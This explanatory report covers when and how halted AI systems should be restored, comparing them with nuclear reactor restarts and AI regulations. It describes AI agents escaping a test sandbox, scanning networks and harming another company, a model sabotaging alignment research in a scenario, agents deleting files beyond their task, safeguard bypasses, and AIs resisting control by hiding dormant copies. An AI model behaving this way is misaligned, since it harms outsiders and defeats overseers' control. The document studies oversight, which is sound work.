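Anthropic changed the safeguards and its relationship with the government before Fable 5 returned on 1 July. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. When the filter blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing resources for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the return by saying the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment"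 with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic retested the reported weakness and says the new filter blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the old and new safeguards. An outside test is better evidence than a company's own, and many of the restorations in 2025 and 2026 were done without one.

A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If attempts are independent, a person who makes 100 has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also has other defences, such as looking for patterns of misuse across many requests.

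CAISI's tests do not fully explain why the government changed its mind. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, the results support lifting the halt but do not explain why the filter was needed before the halt could end. Anthropic's promises may have mattered as much as the filter, but no published evidence confirms or rules this out.

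Whether the restoration was premature depends on what the hazard was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, Amazon's technique gave attackers almost nothing new, and a narrow repair was enough. But Fortune (2026) described a broader fear that people could get round the safeguards, and blocking one technique is weak evidence that they no longer can. Anthropic also reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the public had only had three days to look for one.

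It made sense to restore the two models on different terms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so its safety depends more on who uses it. Selected defenders got Mythos 5 back before Fable 5 returned. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters, but the safety of giving Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users did not depend on those filters.

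### How rivalry shortens a pause

In a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the policy's reasoning that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others went ahead without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

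Rivalry can shorten a pause even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose the first day of extra testing prevents harm worth 12 units to a company, the second day 6, and the *n*th day 12/*n*, because testers find the most obvious faults first. If the company's rivals have paused too, each day costs it 1 unit in delayed sales, and testing is worthwhile for 12 days. If the rivals keep working, the company also loses customers and staff, which raises the cost to 3 units a day. Testing is then worthwhile for only 4 days, although the rivals' choice doesn't change how dangerous the company's model is.

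Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause by a single company. If the most careful developer stops for a year, less careful ones may build the leading models and have more influence over how everyone uses them. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will pause. The argument is also consistent with promising to pause if the other leading developers do. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks to repair a known fault, since OpenAI did this in 2026 and remained a competitor.

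Withdrawing the commitment also removed a restart condition. A company that promises to stop when it can't control its models implies that it won't resume until it can. Without that promise, it has to choose a restart condition during the halt, when each day of delay costs it money.

OpenAI and Anthropic had reversed their usual roles by August. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it was to verify alignment internally. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign and said the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable standards, with no fixed length. Jakub Pachocki,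 OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted tools for coordinating the pace of development between companies and countries. With coordination, a company would lose less ground to its rivals with each extra day of testing, but it would need a way to verify that they had stopped.

### Two forecasts of the decision

Before 2026, two widely read pieces predicted what developers would do after catching a model misbehaving. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, imagines a company that suspects its best model, Agent-4, of sabotaging research into its own alignment. The evidence is circumstantial. For example, the model does better at some of this research when staff add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to hold the work back.

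In the fictional scenario AI 2027, a committee of company and government representatives must decide after a leak whether to keep using an AI model called Agent-4, with a Chinese rival about two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Staff use extra training and better monitoring to make the warning signs disappear, and AI systems later take over and kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down, and researchers find proof that the model has been deceiving them.

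Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar argument in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He doubted that a company using AI for almost all its research would withdraw a model just because it had caught the model trying to escape. Sceptical staff could argue that models often do strange things, and that this one might have been imitating stories about rogue AI. They could add that stopping would be hugely expensive with competitors close behind.

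OpenAI's response in July 2026 was stronger than Shlegeris feared. It stopped using the main prototype and the models derived from it, locked away their weights (the learned values that make up a model), and then paused other training. But the prototype was easy to give up, because only a few staff used it and OpenAI had never meant to release it. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a smaller part in the intrusion, on the grounds that the customers' version had safeguards that had been switched off in the test.

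OpenAI's earlier decisions fit Shlegeris's argument better, because he was considering an escape attempt that the developer catches in time, without harm to an outsider to strengthen the case for stopping. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using a software server to leave messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI later disclosed that the on-call team had nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test. By the time the company acted decisively in July, its agents had harmed another company, and Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

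In the scenario's disastrous ending, the remedies are further training and closer monitoring. OpenAI used both, but it also isolated its models more strictly, which can limit the damage even if training has only taught a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over test results alone, before the model had harmed anyone, which is harder to reconcile with that ending.

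The halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unlike either forecast. The government stopped the models within days, over the developer's objections, because of what people might do with them rather than because the models had misbehaved on their own. Officials acted faster than the divided committee in *AI 2027*, but they reversed the decision in under three weeks.

The events of 2026 are a weak test of both forecasts, which concern models that do most of a company's research. OpenAI could pause a training run while its staff carried on with other work. If its models had been doing nearly all of that work, stopping them would have halted the company's research, and the case for restarting early would have been much harder to resist.

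## Who may lift a halt, and on what conditions

A company can more easily resist pressure to restart a system if the decision belongs to someone who loses no money while it is off. In the United States, for example, the owner of a nuclear reactor that shuts down over major safety problems may need written permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to restart it.

### Permission to restart a reactor

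The usual instrument is a *confirmatory action letter*, in which the NRC sets down what the owner has undertaken to do before restarting. Plants with the worst problems also come under a special process, which the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) describes. This is Chapter 0350 of the agency's inspection manual, and the NRC (2026) still listed the 2023 version as current in August. The process has five main steps:

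1. The head of the NRC's regional office appoints an oversight panel. A senior regional official usually chairs it, with a deputy from headquarters, and the inspector stationed at the plant is normally a member.
2. The panel writes a restart checklist of the problems that the owner must resolve, with their root causes and the repairs. A separate document justifies each item.
3. Inspectors check the repairs. The panel can add serious problems that come to light during the shutdown, and it must record why it let any issue wait until after the restart.
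4. The panel recommends in writing, with reasons, whether the plant is safe to restart. The regional head decides, but two senior officials at headquarters have to agree. If the commissioners themselves ordered the shutdown, they may have to approve the restart too.
5. The panel goes on overseeing the plant for three to six months after the restart, or longer if it sees a need.

Under Chapter 0350, missing evidence keeps a reactor shut, because somebody must show that each item on the list is resolved before the reactor can restart. Missing evidence had allowed the restart at Salem in 1983, when nobody had shown that the automatic shutdown was broken.

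### Davis-Besse

The best-documented case is Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, where both the owner and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had earlier put the burden of proof on those who wanted to shut it down. Early in 2001, cracks appeared in another plant's nozzles, which carry control rods through the reactor's lid. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water could escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting.

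FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. It told the NRC that stopping earlier could be costly and cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick lid. Leaking acid had eaten through to a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

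The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. The agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replying that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern in the extra weeks. The cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the hole.

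Meserve was right that the decision should be judged without hindsight, but the decision was weak even on the evidence available at the time. The GAO found that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it used guidance meant for changes to operating licences. The agency's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, yet it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

Some of that evidence was also false. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) says the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company earned through the delay. The NRC (2006) had separately fined it $5.45 million, a record for the agency.

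The company's own investigators, who interviewed more than 120 people, blamed a focus on production that managers had established in the mid-1990s. According to FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety. Staff assumed a problem was not serious unless somebody proved it was, and the company had restarted the plant and run it for long periods with some degraded parts. The Inspector General accused the NRC of similarly wanting absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The commissioners denied this.

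The confirmatory action letter reversed that burden. The NRC issued it on 13 March 2002, about a week after workers found the hole. The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) records how each of its six commitments ended:

| What the owner had to do | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Keep the damaged parts for investigation | The owner quarantined them and, at the NRC's request, took extra samples before disposing of the old lid |
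| Determine the root cause | The NRC found the owner's explanation plausible but not definitive |
| Find out how far the damage extended | Inspectors first found that the owner's checks had no pass mark and that its staff lacked training. Later inspections were satisfactory |
| Get approval for the repair, or fit a lid that met the rules | The owner fitted an unused lid from a cancelled plant in Michigan, which passed its leak tests |
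| Meet the NRC to obtain approval | The meeting took place on 12 February 2004 |
| Submit a plan for assessing how dangerous the damage had been | The owner submitted it within the 15 days allowed |

The restart checklist went much further, with about 30 items, and the panel revised it three times as inspectors learned more. One item concerned emergency pumps that debris might have damaged during an accident, a fault unrelated to the hole in the lid. Others covered the company's methods for correcting faults and the behaviour of its managers. During the shutdown the NRC found a number of problems that had affected safety systems in the past. If the owner had only replaced the lid, the plant would have restarted with those problems uncorrected.

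Much of the physical evidence for how the hole had formed was missing, but the NRC decided that it understood enough to allow a new lid without being certain of the cause. This was reasonable because the owner had removed the damaged part altogether, and separate investigations had explained why nobody noticed the corrosion for years.

The panel often met the company in public, and the NRC published summaries. On 26 February 2004, the panel's chairman put its conclusion in writing in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004). The regional head, James Caldwell, approved the restart on 8 March. He attached an order requiring annual independent assessments for five years, including of the plant's safety culture, and an inspection of important pressure-bearing parts partway through the next operating cycle.

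The reactor then had to shut down again because of faulty valves, one day after restarting. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown* that the valves had probably been faulty since before 2002 and were not on the NRC's checklist. The objection was fair, since a checklist can cover only problems that its writers know about or think to look for. But the NRC had not relied on the checklist alone, and had inspectors at the plant around the clock. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 26, 2004* (2004), the owner had by then repaired the valves and begun starting the reactor again.

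### Three Mile Island Unit 1

Critics who think outside permission takes too long usually cite Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which was shut for more than six years, compared with two for Davis-Besse. It was undamaged, and was already off for refuelling when the reactor next to it, Unit 2, partly melted down in March 1979. The NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until the agency had held public hearings. Other reactors of the same basic design were running again within months.

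The hearings covered both the equipment and whether the owner was competent and honest enough to run a reactor. They reopened in 1981 when it emerged that operators had cheated in their licensing examinations. Later that year the company discovered corrosion in thousands of the plant's steam generator tubes. In May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one for a restart, but opponents went to court, and the reactor did not start until October.

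Regulation caused only part of the delay. The corroded tubes needed long repairs whatever the NRC did, and the cheating was a good reason to look again at the people who would run the plant. Still, the undamaged reactor stayed shut for years while the NRC decided whether the company could be trusted. That judgment, unlike a pump inspection, has no natural end, because any new misconduct can reopen it. The panel at Davis-Besse also had to judge the owner's management, and it made the task easier by dividing it into specific items with a written basis for closing each one.

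### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

The nearest AI counterpart to a confirmatory action letter came from a privacy regulator. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, did not tell people it was collecting their data, gave out false information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

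| Condition | Position when ChatGPT returned |
|---|---|
| Explain how OpenAI uses personal data in training | Met with a published notice, which new users could read before signing up |
| Let people object to that use, even if they have no account | Met with an online form |
| Let people have false information about them corrected or erased | Partly met. OpenAI offered erasure and said that correction was not technically possible |
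| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Met on paper. OpenAI relied on its "legitimate interests" instead |
| Ask users their age | Met with a button for existing users and a date-of-birth question for new ones |
| Introduce real age verification | Not yet due. OpenAI had until 31 May to submit a plan and until 30 September to carry it out |
| Run a public information campaign | Not yet due. The deadline was 15 May |

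These conditions were specific and public, and anyone could check several of them on the website. The Garante also asked mostly for notices, forms and buttons, which a company can build in days. Both facts help explain why the halt lasted only four weeks.

The conditions worked less well against hazards that came from how people or the model behaved. A twelve-year-old could press a button claiming to be eighteen, so there was little evidence on 28 April that ChatGPT was keeping young children out, and for that hazard the restoration was premature. The Garante accepted a promise with a deadline in place of evidence, which may have been a sensible compromise for a service that many adults used. Erasing a false statement about one person also did not make the model less likely to invent one about somebody else.

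### What the law requires after an AI incident

The Garante could set conditions because it had imposed the halt. Companies themselves impose most halts of AI systems, and the main AI laws leave them free to end those halts.

| Rules | Main duties after an incident | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act. Investigate serious incidents and report them, generally within 15 days | The provider, unless a national authority has banned or restricted the system |
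| EU AI Act: the most powerful general-purpose models | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | The developer, unless the European Commission has ordered a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Reassess the risks if the earlier case for accepting them fails | The developer, after its own assessment |
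| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer |

Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices, a provider that withdraws a system and repairs it needs nobody's permission to bring it back. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027. After a serious incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A similar rule would have stopped Salem's technicians from lubricating the failed parts.

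The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict or recall a model that poses a serious risk across the EU. If the developer offers measures to address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could work much like a confirmatory action letter, with the model's return to the market as part of the agreement. But the Commission must intervene first, and the Act does not require it to do so after every serious incident.

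The code of practice comes closest to a general restart condition. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. A signatory that judges a model's risks unacceptable must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead, but the company itself decides whether the risks are then acceptable.

SB 53 has no such condition, but a company could use the law to create one. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. If a developer committed in its framework not to restore a withdrawn model without an outside test, it could be fined up to $1 million for skipping the test.

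OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) does not name anyone who must approve a system's return to service after an incident, or require the system to stay off until the investigation ends. It commits the company's response teams to investigate the incident's root cause, scope and impact, and then to work on longer-term solutions. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. For details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, it refers readers to the company's older Preparedness Framework.

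### Who decides inside a developer

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but the chief executive does not have to wait for either.

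The advantages of this arrangement are that one identifiable person is responsible, the group must record its reasons, and it can act quickly if a danger develops fast. Its weakness is that the person who decides whether a model is safe enough to return also answers for the company's revenue. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the owner's chief operating officer had to ask a government official for permission.

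It is also unclear how far the framework applies to a restoration. OpenAI designed it for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it offers little guidance on bringing back a chatbot that flatters its users. It requires a review for new frontier models, much more capable agents, and changes in use that make an earlier review out of date. Returning a patched model to its old users may not meet any of these conditions. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working, OpenAI promises to review them, but it does not promise to keep the model off during the review.

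One halt in the framework does have a restart condition. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, which OpenAI could not rule out for Astra, the company must stop developing the model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, and it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

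In late August 2026, OpenAI was still strengthening its rules on who could approve a restart, and other developers seem to have similar gaps. Carlucci and colleagues combined the published frameworks of leading developers with their risk reports and the relevant laws into a description of one generic AI company. They then asked who may give each command, what that person would know, and who sets the rules, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but they named nobody to carry out four important tasks, including reporting incidents and using the power to pause or restrict a system.

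The documents named someone who could expand a deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but no one who could scale one back. Lifting a halt is itself an expansion, so a company organised this way would have someone with clear authority to bring a system back even though no one had clear authority to keep it off.

Carlucci and colleagues studied only published documents, and they caution that companies may have assigned these powers internally. The composite could also hide differences between developers. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive "all final decisions", which presumably include decisions to withdraw a model. But a general power to decide is weaker than a named person's duty to act when a particular warning appears.

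A company would be safer if many people could stop a system and few could restart it. The NRC's guidelines after Salem apply this idea by letting either of two reviewers block a restart. An AI developer could let any on-call engineer halt an agent, but require a safety officer with no sales targets to agree before the agent returns.

### What outside permission costs

An outside reviewer would be more independent than that safety officer, but would also cause more delay. Suppose a company restores 100 systems after patching them, and 20 of the patches are faulty. A reviewer adds ten days to each halt and catches half of the faulty patches. The reviews take away 1,000 days of service and prevent ten bad restorations, so they are worthwhile if a bad restoration does more harm than 100 days of service does good. An agent that might attack strangers' computers could easily do that much harm,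 while a bot that might spam its followers, as Tay did, would do far less. This is a good argument for requiring the reviewer's permission after a few severe kinds of incident and leaving the rest to the company.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer catches only one faulty patch in ten, the threshold rises to 500 days. Expertise is scarce even in an established field. The NRC warns that a single plant under Chapter 0350 is likely to draw staff from all four of its regions, and that this must not weaken the inspection of other plants. NRC inspectors based at Davis-Besse saw acid deposits on the lid before the hole was discovered, but did not recognise what they meant. No AI regulator has staff permanently stationed at a developer.

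A reviewer also depends on what the company discloses. The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant misled an experienced regulator for months. Severe penalties for false statements would help, as would direct access to logs and test results. Some of that material could help attackers, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. Such an auditor could review restorations without a new licensing system.

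The most serious objection to requiring government permission for a restart is that governments can misuse the power to withhold it. Officials could keep a model off the market to favour a rival, or demand concessions unrelated to the fault before allowing it to return. A government can also be too lenient, for instance if it wants a domestic company to stay ahead, so a company that needs permission may still restart as early as it would have on its own.

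Written conditions make both kinds of misuse harder. If a regulator publishes them, outsiders can see whether it has added an unrelated demand or waived an unmet one. Davis-Besse's owner received its list of conditions about a week after finding the hole, and OpenAI received the Garante's conditions within two weeks of the order. Anthropic, by its own account, had nothing so detailed in writing when the US government halted Fable 5. A right to challenge a refusal in court would protect a company further. But opponents of a restart can also go to court, and at Three Mile Island their challenge kept a reactor shut for another four months after its restart was approved.

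## Returning in stages, and the cost of waiting too long

Whoever has the authority to lift a halt can lift it in stages. In a staged return, operators give the system back a little of its work at a time and halt it again if it fails, so each stage provides evidence for deciding whether to start the next.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a way of governing robots and other autonomous systems after deployment. Operators keep measuring how far a system has drifted from its certified behaviour, and cut its authority if it drifts too far. To get that authority back, the system goes through up to four steps:

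1. **Shadow mode.** The system plans its work as usual, but a person confirms every consequential action before it takes effect.
2. **Supervised trial.** The system works under full human oversight, for a set period and on a set list of tasks.
3. **Restoration after an audit.** Auditors check the record of deviations, the analysis of the root cause and the repair.
4. **Revalidation.** A system that has lost its authorisation altogether must also pass full certification again, in tests that include the failure behind its removal.

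Wider exposure comes later. A system becomes eligible for more authority after a long enough period without trouble, but people must review the case before granting it, whereas cuts in authority are automatic. Eide and Holt defend this difference because operators can reverse a needless restriction but may be unable to reverse the harm from too much authority.

They leave the pass marks to each operator. For the agent that deleted files outside its task, the pass marks might look like this:

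| Stage | What the operators observe | What allows the next stage | What triggers a new halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People confirm every deletion | Every request, including those people refuse | 300 requests, at most one of them outside the task | A second such request, or any deletion without approval |
| Supervised trial | Actual deletions, and whether the monitor flags planted failures | 1,000 sessions, at most one of them with a deletion outside the task | A second such session, or any loss that backups cannot restore |
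| Audit | The records, the diagnosis and the exact version tested | An outside auditor agrees that the repair covers every known incident | An incident that the diagnosis does not explain |
| Wider exposure | Failures per session, and new kinds of use | A set number of sessions before each increase | A failure rate above the trial's limit, or any permanent loss |

The first stage depends on people reading what they approve. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, who clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation. The agent then ran a deletion command on the user's home folders. Operators could occasionally insert a harmful request to test whether reviewers refuse it.

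### Fixing the stopping threshold in advance

Suppose the unrepaired agent deleted files outside its task in one session in 200. In a trial of 1,000 sessions, it would do this about five times on average and would stay below the limit of two only about 4 per cent of the time. A well-repaired agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions would reach the limit in only about 0.5 per cent of trials, so the limit distinguishes the two agents quite well. But if the operators raise the limit to four after seeing a second failure because they decide that is fairer, the unrepaired agent's chance of passing rises to about 27 per cent.

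Each extension can seem reasonable at the time, perhaps because the user's instruction was odd or the backup restored the file within minutes. By then customers have the agent back and would complain about losing it again. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff similarly saw no need to stop the ExploitGym test.

Some events should trigger a response the first time they happen. Eide and Holt propose that a robot stop immediately after a collision or excessive force. A robot that suddenly could not recognise people would lose some of its authority at once, while milder signs would only lead to closer monitoring. A single odd reading would need to be confirmed first, because sensors are sometimes wrong, and a rule that permanently reduced authority after every bad reading would eventually leave a properly working robot with none.

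Eide and Holt have not tested the scheme and say they have no data for setting its thresholds, so the first thresholds will be partly guesswork. Operators should therefore also decide in advance how a threshold may change. One rule that would fit the scheme is that they may tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only between stages, with the agreement of someone outside the team.

They also need to plan how to stop. A robot that freezes while lifting a patient out of bed may cause the injury the halt was meant to prevent, so Eide and Holt want it to first return the patient to a supported position and then hand over to a person. An agent halfway through moving a database needs a similar plan.

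### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 6

Nuclear operators have long experience of restarting reactors in stages. Unit 6 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in north-western Japan had been off since March 2012. The plant belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran the Fukushima plant where three reactors melted down in 2011. Motors normally move the unit's 205 control rods, but in an emergency water pressure can push them all into the core.

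On 14 January 2026, a week before the planned start, an alarm signalled a fault in one rod's motor controls. Staff found a defect in the inverter, which regulates the motor's speed, and replaced it. They found no other problem and concluded that only this part was faulty, according to TEPCO's *6号機の状況について（原子炉起動後の警報発生による計画停止）* (2026). In another test on 17 January, an alarm that should have sounded did not, and the start slipped by a day. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reports that TEPCO traced this failure to a wrong setting, corrected it and checked every rod.

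Staff began withdrawing rods at 7.02 pm on 21 January. They had withdrawn 52 of the 205 rods, according to Newsday (2026), when the motor alarm sounded again at 12.28 am, for a different rod. They replaced that rod's inverter too, but the alarm came back at 8.03 am. That afternoon the head of the plant, Takeyuki Inagaki, decided to shut the reactor down. All the rods were fully inserted again 29 hours after staff had begun withdrawing them. Inagaki said the reactor would stay off until staff had found and dealt with the cause.

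Engineers then ran about 600 factory tests with different voltages, cable lengths, loads and temperatures, and about 900 simulations. TEPCO's *6号機 制御棒駆動機構 電動機制御盤の警報発生に関する調査結果ついて* (2026) reports that the current in one of the three wires to a motor occasionally rose slowly when the motor started. This was normal, but the inverters, installed in a 2023 upgrade, had a new feature that wrongly detected the delay as a broken wire. TEPCO switched the feature off for every rod.

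Turning off a warning can hide a fault, but it was defensible here because an older alarm already stopped the drive if a rod failed to move, and because emergency insertion did not use the motors. An AI company that wanted to silence an oversensitive monitor would have to show that another safeguard catches the same failures.

TEPCO tested the control rods one at a time before restarting the reactor on 9 February. It could test several rods moving together only during a start-up, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco prepares for restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit*, so the restart was part of the test.

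More faults appeared in the later stages. Staff first ran the generator at about 20 per cent of its output. They then disconnected it and ran the turbine above its normal speed to confirm that it would shut itself down, before going up to 50 per cent, as JAIF describes. On 17 February there was another false alarm because one computer had sent rod positions to another slightly late, according to TEPCO's *6号機 制御棒引抜阻止警報の発生について* (2026). TEPCO had reviewed 770 upgrades for similar problems less than two weeks earlier. It changed the software during a shutdown already planned for inspections.

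In March an alarm indicated an electrical leak, and TEPCO cut the reactor's output and then stopped generating. Nuclear Engineering International reports that vibration had cracked a metal plate connecting the generator to earth. Commercial operation resumed on 16 April, about 50 days after the original target, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026).

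Whether the January start was premature depends on what TEPCO knew at the time. Its diagnosis of the first alarm was wrong and rested on weak evidence, because a rare fault would probably not have recurred in the next test, whatever staff had replaced. Critics also pointed to a rod that had failed to withdraw in August 2025. In a letter sent two days before the start, *柏崎刈羽原発６号機でたび重なる制御棒トラブル 柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働をやめよ* (2026), FoE Japan and two citizens' groups called on TEPCO to cancel it. They said TEPCO had changed its explanation of the August fault and finally replied that the rod could still be inserted.

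That reply was sound but incomplete. The hazard is a rod that won't go in, because it could prevent a shutdown, while one that won't come out delays a start-up. Water pressure could insert the rods without the motors, so TEPCO had contained the hazard, and the start was not premature for that reason. But with so many rod problems in seven months, TEPCO would have been wiser to run the factory tests before the start.

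The response to the alarm is better evidence that the procedure worked. Staff immediately stopped withdrawing rods, tried one repair and, when the repair failed, shut the reactor down before it had generated any electricity. This caution was expensive. World Nuclear News cites an estimate that running Units 6 and 7 would add 100 billion yen a year to TEPCO's earnings. If each unit contributes half, 50 days of running Unit 6 is worth about 7 billion yen, or $43 million.

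### Where staging fails

An AI agent restored to 20 per cent of its customers is as dangerous to each of them as it would be at full scale, unlike a reactor, which is easier to control and cool at 20 per cent power than at full power. Serving fewer customers only reduces the number of failures, which means a rare one may not appear during the trial. If an agent fails once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Even if the operators add stages of 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, the agent has about a one-in-three chance of completing all three without a failure. If it then handled a million sessions a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

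The rule of three can help operators decide how fast to expand. If one stage passes without a failure and the next has *k* times as many sessions, a failure rate just below the rule's upper bound would produce about 3*k* failures. That is six failures if the number of sessions doubles and 30 if it grows tenfold. Halting the agent at the second failure limits the number, but only if somebody notices the failures promptly.

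Other faults take time to develop. The plate at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa cracked from metal fatigue, which could easily have gone undetected in a short run at any power level. An agent that adds to its own notes for months might also go wrong gradually, so some stages have to be long as well as large.

Stopping at the first failure does not help if the harm is irreversible. Staging also assumes that a faulty system will show its fault when it has the chance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, which operators can handle with automatic cut-offs built for a quick reset, from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control. Such an AI might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines, or start up again once operators relax their containment. Gruetzemacher argues that operators must first eliminate the threat, or they will end up back where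 they started. An AI that resists control could also behave well through every early stage, so a clean record would be poor evidence for giving it more freedom.

Operators also need a way to get back to a safe state after stopping. Hapuarachchi surveyed the public evidence of recovery mechanisms in 50 systems that run AI agents. Of these, 26 were coding harnesses (programs through which a model uses tools on somebody's computer), 12 were runtimes that keep agents working for long periods, and 12 were research systems. Hapuarachchi fixed the method before collecting data and looked for eight mechanisms, including saved checkpoints, undo commands and human approval. Two AI models graded the evidence independently and gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. Other AI agents settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade.

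People had used at least one of the mechanisms on real work in 36 of the 38 harnesses and long-running runtimes. The survey has 128 reports of such use, one for each mechanism used in each system. The agent's run recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. One user's undo command reversed the agent's bad edit but also deleted the user's own uncommitted work. Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to see what had happened and repair it.

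These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was problems posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and people seldom post there when recovery goes smoothly. The gaps in what developers offer are more informative. None of the 38 could reverse an agent's effects on outside systems, such as a payment, and their developers had rarely published measurements of how well recovery worked.

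Operators can find out earlier by rehearsing. TEPCO deliberately triggered the turbine's automatic shutdown before relying on it at higher output. An AI company could deliberately halt its agent halfway through a task while people are still confirming every action, then go back to the last checkpoint and see what is missing.

### What a long halt costs

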